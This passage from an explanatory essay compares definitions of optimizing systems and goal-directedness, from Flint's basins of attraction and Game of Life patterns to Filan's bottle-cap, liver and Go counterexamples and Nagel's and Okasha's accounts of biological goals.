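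The optimizing part of a system is not always fragile. One commenter objected that a well-built AI running on many servers could survive losing several of them and would still be the part doing the optimizing. Flint agreed that duality is not a good test of whether a system contains something like an AI.

A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target while leaving it just as robust. The vase's destination is stored in a few of the robot's memory cells, so changing those cells sends the vase elsewhere. No comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different place, since that would require reshaping the valley. Flint puts the tree in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would require editing the genetic code in all of its cells at once.

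Here the outcome-pattern account comes closest to the internal one. If changing one small part of a system redirects the whole system, that part probably stores something about the target, and an experimenter can discover this without understanding the rest of the mechanism. But a stored target doesn't show that the system searches. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it maintains, though the thermostat never compares possible actions.

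### A program for the square root of two

Flint's most precise example is the gradient descent program from the opening section, which minimizes (x² − 2)². It repeatedly subtracts 0.001 times the slope, 4x(x² − 2), from the current estimate until the slope's absolute value is below 10⁻⁸.

Suppose someone pauses the program and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 4 × 3 × 7 = 84, so the next estimate is 3 − 0.084 = 2.916, and after many more steps the program arrives at the square root of two as before. Flint points out that this is unusual, because most programs crash or give the wrong answer if you overwrite a variable while they are running.

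Flint also says that the interrupted run, given time to converge fully, ends with exactly the same digits as an uninterrupted one. But the program as written stops slightly short of the root, near 1.4142135618 when it climbs from 1 and near 1.4142135630 when it descends from 3. When a commenter asked about the last digit, Flint conceded that most numerical algorithms are not as stable as he had claimed. The target set is therefore a very narrow band around the root rather than a single number, which makes no difference to the definition.

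The edges of the basin matter more. Flint says that the initial estimate "can be any number whatsoever", and this is too strong. One step of the program amounts to

x → x(1.008 − 0.004x²),

so each step multiplies the estimate by the factor in brackets. For estimates between 0 and the root, the factor is slightly above 1 and the estimate grows. Just above the root, it is slightly below 1 and the estimate shrinks. Other starting points behave differently:

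| Starting estimate | Following estimates | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, … | √2 |
| 3 | 2.916, … | √2 |
| −0.1 | −0.1008, … | −√2 |
| 0 | none | stops at 0 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30, … | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.4, 13.5, … | √2 |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5, −225, … | grows without limit |

Negative estimates near zero go to minus the square root of two, whose square is also 2. At zero the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and gives a wrong answer, since the objective there is 4. (A ball balanced on top of a hill also stays where it is.) Past about 15.9 the factor becomes negative, so the step is long enough to carry the estimate across zero. Positive starts between about 15.9 and 21 therefore end at the negative root. Above 21 the estimate crosses zero more than once, and the starts that lead to each root alternate in narrower and narrower bands.

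The bands end at √502, about 22.4, where the factor is −1 and each step only flips the estimate's sign. Beyond that point, each step moves the estimate further from zero, and it soon exceeds the largest number the computer can store. For a step size s, the limit is √(2 + 1/(2s)). Dividing the step size by ten raises the limit to about 70.7, but the program then needs roughly ten times as many steps to converge.

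None of this contradicts the definition, because Flint says that every basin has an edge. But it changes the description of this system. If the target set contains both roots, the basin is almost every number between −22.4 and 22.4. If it contains only the positive root, the basin is much smaller and its outer edge is striped.

The program also shows duality and retargetability on a small scale. It recovers if its estimate is overwritten within these limits, but damage to the loop stops it from working. Replacing the 2 in the formula for the slope with a 3 sends the estimate to the square root of three. Changing the subtraction to an addition makes the program climb the objective instead of descending it. Starting from 1, the estimate then falls slowly to 0, where the objective has a small peak, and starting from 3, it grows towards infinity.

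It is less clear whether the program satisfies the internal account. Flint's code has a line that computes (x² − 2)² at every step, but no other line uses the result, so the program would print the same answer if that line were deleted. Only the slope guides each step, and the programmer derived the slope from the objective.

A program could instead solve the problem by algebra. It finds the three points where the slope is zero (0, √2 and −√2), evaluates the objective at each (4, 0 and 0), and prints the positive root. One commenter considers such a program a clear optimizer and objects that Flint's definition excludes it. The definition requires a system to move towards its target over time, whereas an ordinary optimization problem doesn't involve time. The algebraic program never holds a rough estimate that it could correct after someone overwrote it. On the target account, both programs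 get the same score because they hit the same target.

### Attractors and the meaning of "smaller"

Flint's target sets are attractors, a much older concept from the theory of dynamical systems, which studies anything whose state changes according to a fixed rule. An attractor is a set of states that nearby states move toward. Flint says that his optimizing systems are dynamical systems with one or more attractors. He wonders whether the theory also covers systems that settle in some dimensions but not others, like a ball that can come to rest anywhere along the floor of a long trough. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replies in a review published with the essay that this is entirely standard, since an attractor can be a line or a surface as well as a point.

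Kosoy also argues that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing. The basin is by definition the set of states from which the system heads for the target, so a system that is still in its basin after a perturbation must still head for the target. She is right if the state includes everything the perturbation can change. A barrier across the slope changes the shape of the valley rather than the position of the ball, so the state has to include that shape, and some barriers then put the system outside its basin. The words are at least a useful reminder to define the state this broadly.

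A harder problem is that Flint requires the target set to be smaller than the basin but gives no measure of size. This hardly matters for a ball, but it does for a program that only sets a stored number to zero. The program brings 256 possible states to one if the number takes up 8 bits of memory, and about 18 billion billion states to one if it takes up 64 bits. Counting states would make the 64-bit version an enormously stronger optimizer, although both versions do the same trivial thing. One commenter notes that adding dummy variables of this kind to the description of any system can make it look as powerful as one likes.

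A natural way to score these programs is to take the base-two logarithm of the ratio of the two sets' sizes, which gives 8 bits and 64 bits. This is Yudkowsky's optimization power with every starting state equally likely as the baseline. Flint's definition needs a baseline, or something equivalent, as soon as we ask how small a target is, although it seemed to do without one. The case of the ten million identical bits also applies to it.

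Some systems keep moving in one direction without a final state to reach. A driver who wants to go as fast as possible will try to go faster from any speed, and Flint says that a person trying to make money has no upper bound on their bank balance. Several readers therefore suggested replacing the target set with a ranking of states, which Kosoy regards as more natural for agents. Flint was wary because the problem of trivial targets returns if any ranking is allowed. He allowed that a simple enough ranking might work, but he wanted to keep the idea that an optimizing system gets back on course after it is disturbed.

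### Where the heat goes

Under the second law of thermodynamics, an isolated system drifts towards disorder, so a sealed chamber containing builders and a finished house will, after a very long time, contain only a uniform gas. No closed system therefore tends permanently towards a house or a tree. Flint doesn't consider this a serious problem, since people describe a thermostat as holding a temperature without adding that it will one day decay. He suggests either assuming that the system has an outside source of power or saying that it tends towards its target up to some time T.

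Flint argues that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system, even if disorder is counted as its target, because almost every possible arrangement of matter is already disordered, which makes the target set nearly as large as the basin. A commenter finds this backwards, because a process that gets nearly everything into its target seems strong. They disagree because the commenter judges strength by how reliably the system reaches its target, and Flint by how selective the target is.

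Another commenter raises a physical difficulty that neither repair was designed for. In a closed system, the laws of motion never take two different states to the same state. Two balls released on opposite sides of a valley come to rest at the same spot, but each warms the ground slightly and leaves its molecules moving in a different pattern. If a state describes every molecule, there are at least as many states with the ball at the bottom as there are starting states. The target set is then no smaller than the basin, so the ball fails the test.

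Flint makes the problem worse by insisting, in his discussion of gradient descent, that the states to consider are arrangements of atoms. The problem can be solved by describing the ball only by its position and speed, or by letting the heat leave the system. The ball needs a way to lose energy more than it needs a source of power. With either solution, the observer has to decide which details to leave out.

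With the details left out, many things qualify as optimizing systems. If one end of a metal bar is heated, its temperature evens out again, as it would from any other starting pattern. A large planet near several small ones may pull them all in. Flint accepted the planet as an optimizing system and compared it to the rolling ball. Some philosophers would reject both, and Ernest Nagel excluded a marble in a bowl from his account of goal-directed behaviour.

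### Pandemics and the missing element of learning

Kosoy objects mainly to Flint's hope of using so broad a class to think about AI. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems, and optimizing systems as a subset of AI systems. Another reader noticed that a thermostat passes Flint's test for an optimizing system, so this arrangement would make thermostats AI systems. Kosoy asks for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent. Flint's example of an optimizing system that is not an agent is a tree, which is not an AI system.

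She thinks agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer many environments towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She finds the same idea in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and in Yudkowsky's "cross-domain" optimization. A theory of dangerous optimization that leaves out learning would have to cover pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection; runaway global warming, which tends towards higher temperatures; and even a bubble of altered vacuum spreading from a particle accelerator. These dangers have little in common with AI and need different precautions.

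This is a good objection to using the definition to mark out the risks of AI, but a weaker one to the definition itself, since Kosoy's examples take for granted that the bacteria are optimizing. Flint made a similar concession when someone asked whether a black hole in the middle of a galaxy would count. He said that it would, and that his definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency.

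The size of a system's basin doesn't show whether the system learns. If we include the surroundings in the state, a system that copes with more kinds of surroundings has a larger basin, but it may cope without learning. A ball finds the bottom of any smooth valley by following the same local rule everywhere. It needs no information about the valley and learns nothing there. A robot that fails to get past a fence, tries another way and crosses the next fence at once has been changed by its experience. But the size of its basin reflects how often it succeeds, and would be the same if the robot had come with instructions for every fence.

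### A world with known rules

Many of these disputes are about what belongs to the system and what counts as a perturbation. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar try to settle these questions in the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, where the rules are completely known. The game takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. These rules determine everything that happens, and they don't distinguish cells that belong to an agent from cells that belong to its environment.

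Krakovna and Kumar supply the boundary themselves. They take a pattern p, which plays the part of the system, and a context c, which is the rest of the board. Putting p into c gives a starting board, c(p). A property P is a set of boards and plays the part of the target set. Their definition is then:

p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the board that starts as c(p) eventually reaches a board in P.

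The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds. Their counterpart to the ball in the valley is the eater, a small pattern that can absorb gliders. A glider is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally. In this example, p is the eater, C contains boards with gliders approaching it, and P contains a single board with the eater alone. The gliders disappear and the eater is intact afterwards. A commenter adds that a glider has to come in along a particular diagonal, so the basin is narrower than one might suppose. The commenter also notes that the basin includes the many contexts whose live cells die out by themselves.

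In this setting, a perturbation is part of the starting board. A glider that will hit the eater after a thousand steps is already on the grid at the start, so nobody has to change the board from outside. Krakovna and Kumar acknowledge that one could also define perturbations from outside the game, and think that some of these might have no equivalent within it.

In the block, a square of four live cells, each cell has three live neighbours and survives. No dead cell around it has more than two, so no new cells appear and the block stays as it is. If you delete one corner, the other three cells have two live neighbours each and survive, while the empty corner has exactly three and becomes live, so the block is whole again after one step.

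Adding a live cell directly beside the block, instead of deleting one, wipes out the block in four steps. In the first step, two of the block's cells die because they now have four live neighbours, and two dead cells nearby come to life. The board therefore still has 5 live cells after the first step, then 3, 2 and 0 after the next three.

Krakovna and Kumar say that the block is not an optimizing system, comparing it to a bottle cap, which keeps water in but does not put spilled water back. Yet the block and its four damaged versions form a basin of five patterns that all lead to the block. Under the formal definition, we can calculate that the block withstands deletions but not additions. Whether recovering from four kinds of damage is enough to make it an optimizing system remains an open question.

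The authors first listed the empty board as an optimizing system, because it becomes empty again after someone adds a few live cells that are bound to die. They dropped the example after realizing that any finite pattern recovers equally well from such cells if they are far enough away. A single live cell in empty space, for instance, has no live neighbours and dies at the next step, whatever is going on elsewhere. By that standard, every finite pattern would count as an optimizing system. A commenter suggested separating the parts of a board that can't affect each other in time and judging each on its own.

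Even in a world this simple, it is unclear how to decide whether one target set is smaller than another. Krakovna and Kumar consider measuring a set by the number of boards in it, the number of live cells on those boards, the size of the rectangle needed to enclose them, or the length of the shortest program that describes the set. They don't find any of these clearly correct and leave the question open.

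Under their definition, a pattern is retargetable if a small change can make it robust for a different target. A glider gun fires gliders one after another, and rotating it can aim them at any quarter of the board. The rotation changes many cells but takes few words to describe, so here too, whether the change is small depends on the measure. Life patterns can also form a general-purpose computer, and changing its input changes the result it works towards.

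Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change to the input gives the computer a new target, a stray glider that makes the same change will also retarget it. Similarly, an accident could redirect Flint's robot by changing the memory cells that its owner uses to redirect it.

Very few Life patterns are robust. A commenter on *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* explains that changing almost anything in a typical large pattern makes it collapse into scattered debris. At the time, it was an open problem whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell.

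## A bottle cap, a liver and what would have happened without them

Another way to test a system is to take it away and see what changes. Without its thermostat, a room in January gets cold. This suggests a counterfactual version of the outcome-pattern account, which compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. On this version, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective scores much higher than it would if the system were absent or were doing something random. For a system S and an objective u,

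difference = E[u with S] − E[u without S, or with the parts of S scrambled],

where E stands for the average.

This is close to the target account when the baseline is "the world without S". It is also the only kind of measure, up to a choice of unit, that meets all six formal conditions in *Optimisation Measures*. Unlike Flint's definition, it attributes the result to one part of the world.

In 2018, Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, published two counterexamples to definitions of this type. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he worried that programmers might unknowingly train a neural network that optimizes for something they did not intend, and he wanted a way to check the code for this. Yudkowsky's predictive approach doesn't help someone who has the code and can compute what it will do.

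### Two things that make a difference

Filan's first counterexample, credited to Abram Demski, is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. If the cap were missing, loose or punctured, the water would evaporate, or spill when somebody knocked the bottle over, so the cap greatly affects how much water stays in the bottle. Filan denies that the cap is optimizing for this. It is a rigid object, and its designer was the one who wanted the water to stay inside. *Defining optimization* still lists the cap as a difficult case, because adding one small object drastically reduces the number of states the water can reach.

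Filan admits that the cap is not a very compelling counterexample to Yudkowsky. "A rigid object of a certain shape" describes a cap more simply than any goal does, so Yudkowsky's rule about message length excludes it. But Filan is uneasy with this answer. Some programs pursue a goal badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from their code. The rule might exclude them too, though he thinks they should count as optimizers.

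His second counterexample is his own liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. His liver is also close to the best possible one for his bank balance. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do instead that would make him much richer.

The liver is a complex organ with a long full physical description, so we can't dismiss it as a rigid object. "It does whatever makes its owner richest" is much shorter. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver "detoxifies various metabolites, synthesizes proteins, and produces biochemicals necessary for digestion", but he concedes that this is a *less* precise account of what the liver does. It is presumably less precise because it doesn't specify how much of each protein to make, whereas the amount that would make the owner richest is, in principle,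 a definite number. Preferring the longer and vaguer description therefore needs a justification other than brevity or precision.

### An optimizer that makes no difference

The cap and the liver make a difference without optimizing. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later described the reverse, an optimizer that makes no difference or even a negative one. He adapted it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's type of thought experiment, which challenges the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. In one such experiment, a neuroscientist has secretly put a chip in Alice's brain that will force her to shoot Bob if she decides not to. She decides to shoot him and does so, and the chip never activates. Alice seems responsible for the shooting, although it would have happened anyway.

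In Filan's version, he is playing the board game Go reasonably well. He imagines what would follow from various moves and plays the ones that make a win more likely. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if Filan dies, vanishes or starts playing terrible moves. Shin would play better than Filan would have, so removing Filan or scrambling his parts makes his side *more* likely to win. By the counterfactual definition, he is not optimizing for a win and even seems to be optimizing for a loss.

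The figures in this table are invented. They assume that a side with nobody to play for it loses.

| System | Outcome | Chance with the system | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Water still in the bottle after a month | 0.98 | 0.10 | +0.88 |
| Liver | Owner richer after a year | 0.70 | 0.01 | +0.69 |
| Go player, no backup | Player's side wins | 0.80 | 0 | +0.80 |
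| Go player, equally good backup | Player's side wins | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Go player, Shin as backup | Player's side wins | 0.80 | 0.99 | −0.19 |

The cap scores higher than any of the players. The three players think the same thoughts and make the same moves, but their scores range from +0.80 to −0.19 because of somebody they don't know about. The definition measures how much an outcome depends on a system, which helps when deciding whether to replace the system, but it doesn't show whether the system is pursuing that outcome.

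Changing the baseline would help only with the Go game. Altair accepts in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) that the amount of optimization depends on what one measures against, and a baseline without Filan *or* Shin gives +0.80 again. But to choose this baseline, the observer has to know that Shin is a second player on Filan's side, and so has to recognize an optimizer before applying the test for one. The cap and the liver have no backup to remove, so the new baseline doesn't help with them.

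A reply to Filan's Go example changes the objective instead. If he truly wanted only his side to win, he ought to let Shin play, so by not doing so he fails to optimize for that. He may still be optimizing very effectively for winning by himself, or for having fun. His score for winning by himself is positive, since he can't do that if he isn't there. To stop people from inventing an objective to fit any behaviour, the reply requires objectives to be simple, an approach it attributes to Vanessa Kosoy.

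The person replying sees a problem with this, because Filan doesn't know Shin is there. A woman has spent her life in a room with a button, and people outside have given her every possible piece of evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. She likes paintings, so she presses it often. Judged by results, she is optimizing for the destruction of paintings.

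We could avoid this verdict by considering all the situations in which someone might receive such proofs, since the button would work as advertised in most of them, but we would need probabilities for those situations. Using our own would make anyone who starts from different assumptions look foolish, while using hers would require us to find out how she represents the world, so we would no longer be looking only at outcomes.

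### Asking about the whole system

Flint discusses both 2018 examples in *The ground of optimization*. He describes the bottle's state by the positions of its water molecules. With the cap on, the water ends up inside the bottle only if it starts there, so the basin of attraction is no wider than the target set. If someone puts a single molecule outside, nothing brings it back. Flint compares the capped bottle to a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but wouldn't reassemble itself if it broke.

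This rules out the bottle cap, but not merely for being simple or passive. Flint told a reader that a container built to evaporate water from anywhere inside it and condense it in the middle would be an optimizing system, much like a ball rolling downhill.

His answer about the liver is different. The person and the surrounding economy form an optimizing system, since the person can overcome many obstacles to making money, and the liver is a necessary part of that system. But he thinks the question of whether the liver is the optimizer has no answer in general. Someone might similarly ask whether a fuel pump is the true engine of locomotion because a car won't run without it, or whether a planet or the star it circles is doing the orbiting. Flint considers these questions mistaken because they assume that one part must be uniquely responsible. He would ask only whether the whole system optimizes.

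Refusing to ask which part of a system optimizes avoids the absurd verdict but doesn't explain why it is absurd. The question sometimes has an answer, since Flint is willing to call a robot moving a vase the part that optimizes. It also seems clear that the liver is not optimizing for money. And the refusal wouldn't help Filan's programmer, who wants to know about one network inside a larger system.

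In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair tries to locate the optimizer in a Game of Life board. He proposes changing some cells, running the board again, and checking whether it still reaches the same kind of result. If it doesn't, the optimizer was at least partly in those cells. But changing empty cells might create a glider that destroys the optimizer, like an asteroid. He would call the absence of asteroids a prerequisite for optimization rather than part of the optimizer. A liver seems to be a similar prerequisite for earning money, but removing it stops the earning just as removing the brain would, so the test doesn't distinguish the liver from the brain. The test would also miss the Go player with a backup, because his side still wins after he is removed.

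Filan thinks that under Flint's definition he counts as optimizing to win in the Go example, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. This is too generous to the definition. The system made up of the board, Filan and Shin tends towards a win for Filan's side even if somebody removes Filan, but it would also do so if he were a beginner choosing moves at random, because Shin would step in. Flint's definition therefore classifies the whole system correctly, but it doesn't settle whether Filan himself is optimizing. To settle that, we have to consider a different system in which he plays without a backup.

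### More environments, and hostile ones

A commenter on Altair's draft says that a bottle cap isn't an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in the bottle if its surroundings change. One of the first people to reply to Filan makes a similar point by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms that is determined to stay on its bottle. Humans could probably never get it off. An ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances, and hardly ever when someone is trying to remove it. The respondent concludes that a genuine optimizer succeeds in a much larger set of environments, including hostile ones.

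This separates the two caps. It also helps with the Go player if we average over many games. Suppose Shin is waiting in one game out of a hundred and nobody is waiting in the others. With the invented figures above, the player's average difference is 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.01 × 0.19, or about +0.79. But if a stronger coach attends every game the player ever plays, the average is negative, and to get a positive one we would have to include games that never happen.

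Someone objected to the superintelligent cap by asking how to count and weight the circumstances. A boulder does better than a person in many realistic situations, for instance at staying where it is through a storm. So "more environments" has no definite meaning until we specify which environments count and how much.

The liver is the bigger problem for this reply. In almost any job, country or economic crisis, people with a liver earn more than they would without one. The liver affects income across an enormous range of environments, including hostile ones, because its owner deals with the difficulties they present.

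### Designers and nearer goals

Another reply to Filan is that earlier optimizers produced both of his examples: people designed the cap, and natural selection produced the liver. On this view, the counterfactual difference shows that an optimizer for the objective produced the system, not that the system is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that the cap is optimized to hold water but doesn't optimize, since the search took place in the designer's head.

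Filan answered that this would make the Earth's crust downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be none without it. The proposer then added that the system must be a causal result of the optimizer. This rules out the crust, which is much older than any hotel chain. It also helps rule out the liver, because livers are older than banks and no earlier process shaped them to increase bank balances. Filan explains the connection between livers and bank balances through evolution, which favoured organisms that reproduce a lot, something that has much to do with the abilities that now earn money.

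Descent therefore explains why caps and livers are so useful, but it can't show that they aren't optimizers. Stockfish is an optimizer even though it also has designers who wanted it to win. One reader suggested asking whether the designer could do the job as well without using the same process. A person could hold a hand over a bottle, but nobody can play Go as well as the program AlphaZero without running its algorithm. This test may separate AlphaZero from the cap, but it doesn't separate it from the liver, since nobody can do a liver's work by hand either. Descent also doesn't help with the Go player, because what he came from has no bearing on who is standing behind him.

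Another respondent focused on how the liver affects the bank balance. It does so only through its owner's health, so health is a better candidate for what the liver optimizes. But health also depends on nearer effects, such as the removal of particular substances from the blood. If we always prefer the nearer effect, we end up saying that the liver optimizes for exactly its own physical effects, which brings back the problem of trivial targets. The respondent therefore proposed a penalty for complicated objectives, with complexity measured in terms of the observer's own concepts. "Health" might then be the best description for most people, while a medical scientist might prefer the one about metabolites and proteins.

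This deals with the bank balance, but the cap still counts as an optimizer because it acts on the water directly. It doesn't change the Go player's score either. It also needs a further condition, because a chess player wins through nearer effects such as capturing pieces, and we still say that the player is trying to win. A good player will sacrifice a queen when that leads to checkmate, whereas a liver won't stop keeping its owner healthy when illness would pay better, for instance through an insurance policy. To see which objective a system pursues, we have to look at cases where the near and far objectives conflict. The original definition doesn't do that because it makes only a single comparison.

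### Looking at the algorithm

One reader proposed defining an optimizer by parts of its mechanism. An optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of acting on it, and connect the sensing to the acting so that some objective tends to increase. A bottle cap senses nothing and has only one way to behave. A liver responds to the blood but not to the bank account. The Go player sees the board and chooses among moves, whoever is behind him. The definition classifies all three cases as Filan wanted. But a thermostat also qualifies, and so might a bubble rising through water towards lower pressure, if we say the bubble has the "option" of going another way.

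Another reader took bubbles as a reason to give up on an objective definition. Bubbles in boiling water form, move along a pressure gradient, grow, split, merge and vanish, which from the outside looks a lot like what bacteria do. The reader thought that we don't treat bubbles as agents, because we understand how they work, and that we call something an optimizer only because we don't understand how it works.

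Filan disagreed, giving the example of the upper confidence bound algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. It tracks each machine's average payoff, adds a bonus for machines it has rarely tried, and picks the machine with the highest total. Filan said that even if he understood a device running this algorithm down to the physical level, and could build another at will, it would still seem to him to be optimizing.

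He concluded that a definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm a system implements. Gradient ascent, for example, is an optimization algorithm because we can tell that each step improves the objective a little. Ideally, people could check whether a system is an optimizer without running it, since one purpose of the definition is to help them avoid running optimizers by accident.

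Such a check is possible for Flint's square-root program, which uses gradient descent. Without running the program, we can show by algebra that from any estimate between about −22.4 and 22.4, other than zero and the two roots, the next step lowers (x² − 2)². But this proof requires the objective and a formula for each step, and a trained network comes with neither, only a very large collection of numbers.

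In a later review of his argument, Filan still held that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He hoped for a definition that would let people tell whether a controller was an optimizer by examining its mechanism, without running it. As far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

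## A bacterium swimming toward food and the idea of a biological goal

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by alternating between runs, when it swims in a roughly straight line, and tumbles, when it turns in a random new direction. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, note that runs last longer when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. A cell therefore spends more time swimming up the gradient than down it and, on average, drifts toward the source.

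To do this, the cell has to detect that the concentration is rising. It is only about two thousandths of a millimetre long, so the concentrations at its two ends hardly differ, and it compares concentrations over time instead. When its receptors bind the chemical, a tumble becomes less likely. Over the next few seconds, the cell attaches small chemical groups to the receptors, which cancels this effect. These groups act as a short memory of the recent concentration. While the concentration keeps rising, the memory lags behind and the run tends to continue. When the concentration stops rising, the memory catches up and tumbling returns to its usual rate.

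This mechanism doesn't store the food's location or a target concentration. The cell resembles Flint's square-root program, which follows a slope and never uses the value of its objective. The cell doesn't look anything up in a ranking either, though an observer can describe the link between receptors and tumbling as a ranking in which more is better. It does something like a search, since each tumble produces a random direction and the cell swims longer in good directions. But it tries its options by swimming in them, whereas Hubinger and colleagues require a search inside the system. So the bacterium seems not to qualify as an optimizer under the internal account, though it fits the outcome-pattern account well.

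Long before anyone called bacteria optimizers, biologists and philosophers disagreed about cases like this and asked what it takes for a process to have a goal.

### Nagel's three views

In 1977, the philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished three views of goal-directedness: the intentional view, the program view and the system-property view. Okasha examines all three in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022).

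The intentional view starts from a person who consciously pursues a goal. The person mentally represents the goal, and the intention to achieve it causes the action. This explains how behaviour can be directed at something that hasn't happened yet without the future causing the present. Nagel objected that the view can't cover machines, parts of organisms, or organisms that have no intentions. He also considered a version that Andrew Woodfield had defended in 1976. Woodfield held that our core concept of a goal involves wanting, but that we also have a broader concept that applies whenever an inner state suitably like wanting produces a process.

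Nagel didn't think this helped. He considered a tadpole's development into a frog clearly goal-directed, but saw nothing in the tadpole's genetic material that resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha thinks he was right about the tadpole. The bacterium may be a slightly better candidate for having something like a desire, since it has an inner state that tracks its surroundings and affects how it moves. But wanting something requires a state that is about the thing wanted, and the cell's memory is about a concentration it has already encountered.

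The biologist Ernst Mayr held the program view, in which an evolved program, chiefly instructions in DNA, guides a goal-directed process toward an end point. One of his examples is a bacterium moving to an area with more oxygen. The program exists before the process starts, so again no future event has to cause the process. Mayr distinguished closed programs, which are fixed, from open programs, which learning can modify. He thought feedback makes such processes more precise but isn't what makes them goal-directed.

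Nagel found the idea of an open program obscure. He also thought the view counted too many processes as goal-directed, since the knee reflex is programmed but doesn't seem to have a goal. His main objection was that nobody can observe the program. People judge whether a process is goal-directed by watching it, so he looked for a definition based on behaviour.

Okasha replies that this confuses how we detect a goal with what makes something a goal. Doctors may recognize measles by its rash, but a patient has measles because of a virus. Similarly, we may have to watch a bacterium to learn that its movement has a goal, even if what gives it that goal is inside the cell. Okasha rejects the program view for a different reason. Whether a gene is active often depends on conditions outside it, so he doubts that the genome works as a program that starts and controls these processes. The genes of *E.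 coli* specify its receptors, motors and the proteins that connect them, but it would be hard to find a destination in those genes.

The system-property view, which Nagel preferred, makes goal-directedness depend on how a system's parts are organized and how it behaves as a result. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed an early version in 1943, based on negative feedback, in which a departure from some state causes a change that reduces the departure. Nagel also drew on work by Gerd Sommerhoff. He held that goal-directed systems have two main properties, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines as follows:

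- A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, and so stays on course for that outcome.
- A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes.

The bacterium has both persistence and plasticity, as McShea and Babcock (2024) explain in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*. Water resistance and the cell's imperfect machinery keep knocking it off a straight path, but it recovers as long as it stays in the gradient. It can also enter the gradient at any point and begin to climb. Persistence and plasticity correspond closely to Flint's perturbations and basin of attraction, so the system-property view is in effect an older outcome-pattern account with an added requirement about mechanism.

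### Water in the blood and a marble in a bowl

Nagel's standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys pass more water out as urine after someone drinks a lot, and hold water back after heavy sweating. The process is plastic because it returns to 90% from above or below, and persistent because it compensates for drinking, heat and exercise.

A marble in a bowl also returns to the same place from many starting points and after many knocks. Nagel did not want to count it as goal-directed, so he added a condition that he took from Sommerhoff and called orthogonality. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure, but it is meant to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law. Roughly, the thing that gets disturbed and the thing that corrects the disturbance must be able to vary independently. The same excess of water in the blood can occur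 with a strong response from the kidneys or, if they are diseased, with no response. The marble has no separate part that could fail to respond. Given its position and the shape of the bowl, gravity determines the force that pushes it back.

The bacterium passes this test. A mutation can leave a cell able to swim but unable to respond to the gradient, so the rise in concentration and the longer run are separate events that a mechanism connects. The thermostat passes for the same reason.

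But the result depends on how much detail we include when describing a system, as it did with Flint's ball. If we include every molecule of the kidneys, physical law determines their response to extra water too, and the condition doesn't specify which details to leave out. Okasha concludes that no version of the system-property view has excluded the marble while also handling the problems of failure and rival goals.

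### Missing goals and rival goals

A process can have a goal that it never reaches. People have searched for the Holy Grail, but as the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out, an object that doesn't exist can't provide feedback. Okasha gives the example of a salmon swimming toward the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. Rosenblueth and his colleagues themselves described machines that keep overshooting their targets and never settle.

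If a system can have a goal without reaching it, its behaviour may fit several goals equally well. Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole that nothing comes out of. The cat might be waiting for a mouse, but its behaviour also fits waiting for other prey.

The obvious reply is to ask what the cat would do in other circumstances. If a mouse appeared, the cat would chase it and catch it, so its goal is to catch a mouse. Tugby thinks this is the best option for anyone who wants to define goals by behaviour, but he gives several counterexamples:

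- The cat's owner is ready to offer it some salmon the moment a mouse appears. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although it was waiting for one until that moment.
- The same cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the test also says that it was crouching there in order to get cream.
- A bird of prey always misses slightly and wounds its victims. It behaves as if wounding were its goal, when its goal is to kill.

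The salmon has the same effect as the stronger Go player behind Filan's chair. In both cases, what somebody else is ready to do changes the answer without changing the system in question. Woodfield considered adding the condition that no obstacles are present. But nobody can list every obstacle in advance, and if "obstacle" means whatever would stop the cat from catching the mouse, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

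Another reply places the goal inside the system. If the cat has an inner state that represents a mouse, a mouse is its goal, even if none ever appears. Okasha favours something like this. He adds that people often give up on their goals, so their behaviour isn't especially persistent, and he suspects we count it as goal-directed because we know they have goals in mind. He doesn't require the representation to be conscious, since cognitive scientists regularly attribute unconscious representations to parts of the brain. Tugby objects that we can't easily say that simple goal-directed systems represent anything.

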